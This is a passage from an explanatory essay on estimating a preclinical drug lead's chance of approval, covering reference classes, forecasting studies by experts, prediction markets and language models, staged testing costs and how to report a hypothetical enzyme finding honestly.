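| **Chance of an approved drug** | **0.1%** | **1%** | **4%** | Calculated |

The first row's guess starts from Hingorani and colleagues' estimate that about 3.3% of the target–disease pairs companies study are causal. The second row's guess starts from the ratio of 10 above, which falls to about 4 if bias turns a tenth of otherwise negative results positive. The ratio should fall further because E may matter in cultured cells but not in patients.

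The calculation also assumes that somebody starts a drug project, which does not happen for most published findings. The top of the range looks too high. If 35% of projects reach trials and 6.7% of those drugs win approval, about 2.3% of all projects succeed. Drug projects usually begin with more evidence than one experiment in a dish, so a figure above 2% for E would be hard to defend.

### When reference classes disagree

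A drug for liver scarring could be classed as a treatment for digestive disease or, because obesity and diabetes often lead to scarring, for metabolic disease. In Chancellor's data, the likelihood of approval from Phase I is 5.6% in gastroenterology (excluding inflammatory bowel disease) and 14.8% in metabolic disease, so the choice of class matters about as much as genetic support does. One reason to prefer the lower figure here is that Chancellor lists NASH, an inflammatory liver disease that can cause scarring, among the diseases with especially poor success rates.

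You can compromise between a narrow class and a broad one by adding some cases from the broad class to the narrow one. In the invented example from the start, regulators had approved 1 of 25 liver drugs and 10% of drugs overall. Adding 20 imaginary drugs with the overall success rate, and so 2 more approvals, gives 3 out of 45, or 6.7%. Adding 100 gives 8.8%. The right number to add depends on how much liver drugs differ from other drugs, which is a matter of judgement.

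Old cases can also mislead because success rates change. Chancellor reports that the Phase I success rate was over 75% in 2006–2008 and below 40% in 2021–2023. If the Phase I rate stayed at 40% and the success rates of later phases did not change, a drug entering Phase I would have a 5.7% chance of approval rather than 6.7%.

A company that could class the same drug as a metabolic, rare-disease or AI-enabled programme might choose whichever class has the best record. Choosing the class before looking up its success rate helps to prevent this. It also helps to repeat the calculation for each plausible class, because if the decision would be the same at 5.6% and at 14.8%, nobody needs to settle which class is right.

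The success rate for any class already reflects the feature that defines it. Someone who starts from the success rate for rare diseases shouldn't then raise the odds because the disease is rare.

### Can experts spot the exceptions?

An average can hide well-founded leads. Programmes with genetic support do better than the average, and scientists who work on a lead know things about the experiment, the target and the patients that no database records. But ignoring the base rate is justified only if people can tell which leads are exceptions before the results are in.

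For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017) asked 138 cancer researchers to forecast the results of the first six mouse experiments in the cancer replication project. On average, the researchers gave a repeat a 75% chance of being statistically significant and a 50% chance of matching the original effect size. When the paper appeared, results were available for five of the repeats, and none was statistically significant or matched the original effect size.

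The study measured accuracy by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.40. Those who felt more confident did worse, and researchers did no better on papers close to their own work. Researchers whose own papers were highly cited did somewhat better.

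Someone who had forecast Amgen's 11% success rate every time would have scored 0.01. But any pessimistic forecaster would score well on five failures in a row, and those failures can't show whether researchers can tell good findings from bad ones.

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues asked the scientists in charge of newly registered clinical trials to forecast their own trials' results (*Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, 2022). For the 104 trials with known outcomes, the average forecast was a 59.6% chance of a significant benefit on the main measure, and 43.3% of the trials found one. The forecasts' Brier score, a measure of error, was 0.25, no better than always answering 50%. The investigators were further off about timing. They forecast a 72% chance of finishing on schedule, and 13% of the trials did.

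They were much better at ranking trials. In a randomly chosen pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful one had the higher forecast about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Statisticians call this figure the AUC. Some of this skill may come from simple facts that a good reference class would also capture, such as whether regulators had already approved the treatment for some use, which was true in 40% of the trials.

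Suppose a judge could rank programmes entering Phase I by their chance of approval with the same skill, and the judge's scores for good and bad programmes followed bell curves of equal width. About 23% of the top-ranked tenth would win approval, compared with 6.7% of all programmes. Expert judgement can therefore improve the odds considerably, but more than three-quarters of the top-ranked programmes would still fail. It makes sense to use an expert's opinion to move a lead's estimated chance of success up or down from the base rate, but to distrust the percentage the expert gives.

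### Prediction markets and language models

Combining many people's forecasts helps somewhat. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a forecast. *Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled markets on 103 replications in the social and behavioural sciences and found that they were right 73% of the time. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) reported on markets for replications of classic psychology experiments. The correlation between price and outcome was 0.43, with a margin of error from 0.07 to 0.69. Traders expected 70% of the experiments to replicate, and 57% did. Traders in the pooled markets were also too optimistic, by about 14 percentage points.

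Allyn (2026), in *Kalshi and Polymarket bets on clinical trials criticized as 'ghastly'*, reports that the two platforms take bets on trial outcomes and FDA approvals. The platforms argue that this gives patients valuable information, while researchers warn that it could encourage insider trading and interfere with drug development. Insider trading may make the prices more accurate, but it would also make the markets harder to defend.

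Language models have shown modest skill at predicting trial results. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested models from 2025 on trials whose results were not yet public at a cut-off date. In the later of two test sets, the best model was 74% accurate at predicting whether a treatment would significantly beat its comparator, compared with 50% for guessing and 68% for a small neural network trained on basic facts about past trials. That network and another simple statistical model beat all the language models at predicting whether a trial would meet a given goal.

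The team also gave the models more evidence. Results from similar completed trials, which amount to a reference class, often improved the forecasts slightly. Animal and observational studies consistently made the forecasts worse in early tests. Perhaps the models gave too much weight to encouraging animal results, as many people do.

Newer models can seem much better at predicting trial outcomes than they are. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) tested whether four of them could predict which Phase III cancer trials would run to completion. On 675 past trials, Claude Opus 5.5 reached an AUC of 92%. But many of the trials were evidently in the models' training data, because the models could give the exact registry number for 43% to 69% of them from a description of the design. The number of patients listed in the registry also provided information about the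 outcome, since for a stopped trial it is the number enrolled before the trial stopped.

Fezzi then withheld that number and used 136 trials that the registry first listed as finished or stopped after 1 December 2025. The AUC fell to between 57% and 72%, with Claude highest. Claude scored 82% on the 43 trials that ended after its training data cutoff, but only nine of those had stopped early. Completing a trial also doesn't mean it succeeded, and lack of benefit was the stated reason for only about 16% of the stopped trials in the main sample.

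None of these forecasters comes close to replacing an experiment. Their best use may be to decide which experiment to run first.

### Believing a lead and pursuing it

Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare laboratory research to a "diagnostic machine" that sorts hypotheses into those worth testing in patients and those to drop. With a medical test, the best cut-off depends on what each kind of mistake costs, and the same is true here. In the simplest case, a trial is worth running if:

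chance of success × value of success > cost of the trial

If an approved drug is worth $1 billion and the trials cost $100 million, a lead needs more than a 10% chance of success to justify the trials. A lead with a 1% chance falls far short. If a company took 1,000 such leads into trials and 10 succeeded, it would spend $100 billion to produce drugs worth $10 billion.

Cheap tests change the result. The table below uses invented figures and assumes two laboratory tests, each of which passes 80% of the good leads and 10% of the bad ones.

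| Step | Leads tested | Good leads among them | Cost per lead | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell experiment, different method | 1,000 | 10 | $100,000 | $100 million |
| Careful animal study | 107 | 8 | $2 million | $214 million |
| Human trials | 16 | 6.4 | $100 million | $1.6 billion |

The company spends about $1.9 billion and gets drugs worth $6.4 billion, a gain of roughly $4.5 million per initial lead. A lead that was 99% likely to fail was worth spending $100,000 on, but not $100 million.

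The gain depends on the animal study catching mistakes that the cell experiment missed. If every lead that passed the cell experiment also passed the animal study, 107 leads would enter trials at a cost of $10.7 billion. Only 8 would succeed, and the company would lose about $3 billion.

Even in the good case, the two tests reject 3.6 of the 10 leads that would have worked. The company would never learn of these false negatives. GLP-1 nearly became one of this kind. Whether a more lenient cut-off is worthwhile depends on how many extra trials of useless drugs it would cause.

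Companies may also be neglecting some of their better leads. Minikel and colleagues identified 1,147 targets that had a drug in human trials for some disease and genetic support for at least one disease. Companies had tried only a third of these targets in a disease with genetic support, and overall, uses without genetic support outnumbered those with it by 17 to 1. Where people have already taken a suitable drug safely, testing it in a disease with genetic support should cost much less than developing a new one.

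A company can lose money on nearly every lead if a few succeed, but a patient with a scarred liver cannot spread the risk that way and needs treatment now. Even if the lead is right, an approved drug is probably more than ten years away. Putting off an established treatment to wait for it would be unwise, as would buying an unproven E blocker online. Joining a trial may still be reasonable, though investigators tend to overrate their own trials.

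A scientist can sensibly spend years on a hypothesis that is probably false if the answer would be valuable. So the time and money that people invest in a lead aren't evidence that it is true.

### How to report a lead

Exaggeration often comes from starting with a claim the evidence supports, such as an effect in cells, and ending with one it doesn't, such as a treatment for patients. Accurate numbers can also mislead. Genetic support raises the chance of success from about 6 in 100 to 16 in 100. Reporting this only as "2.6 times as likely" makes the odds sound good, even though most candidates with genetic support still fail.

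A fair report therefore gives the size of the effect and its margin of error, and makes clear what the scientists tested it in. It also needs the number of candidates they tried, because the best of 30 results is likely to be an overestimate. Readers should learn whether an independent group has repeated the work, who stands to profit, and how often similar leads have succeeded. For E, an honest summary might read:

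*Blocking an enzyme called E reduced scar tissue production by 40% in one experiment on human liver cells. The margin of error runs from 10% to 70%. The team tested 30 enzymes and this was the strongest result, so the true effect is probably smaller. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment or tried blocking E in animals or people. Perhaps 1 in 100 leads at this stage becomes an approved drug, though that figure is partly guesswork. The team will next test whether cells without E respond to the drug. If they do, the drug works in some other way.*

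A headline such as "Scientists switch off liver scarring" could describe the same experiment. Adding "in cells" would make it much less misleading.

If the next experiment fails, its result deserves as much attention as the first. It may get less, since even the largest studies of famous biomarkers have been cited far less often than the original claims.
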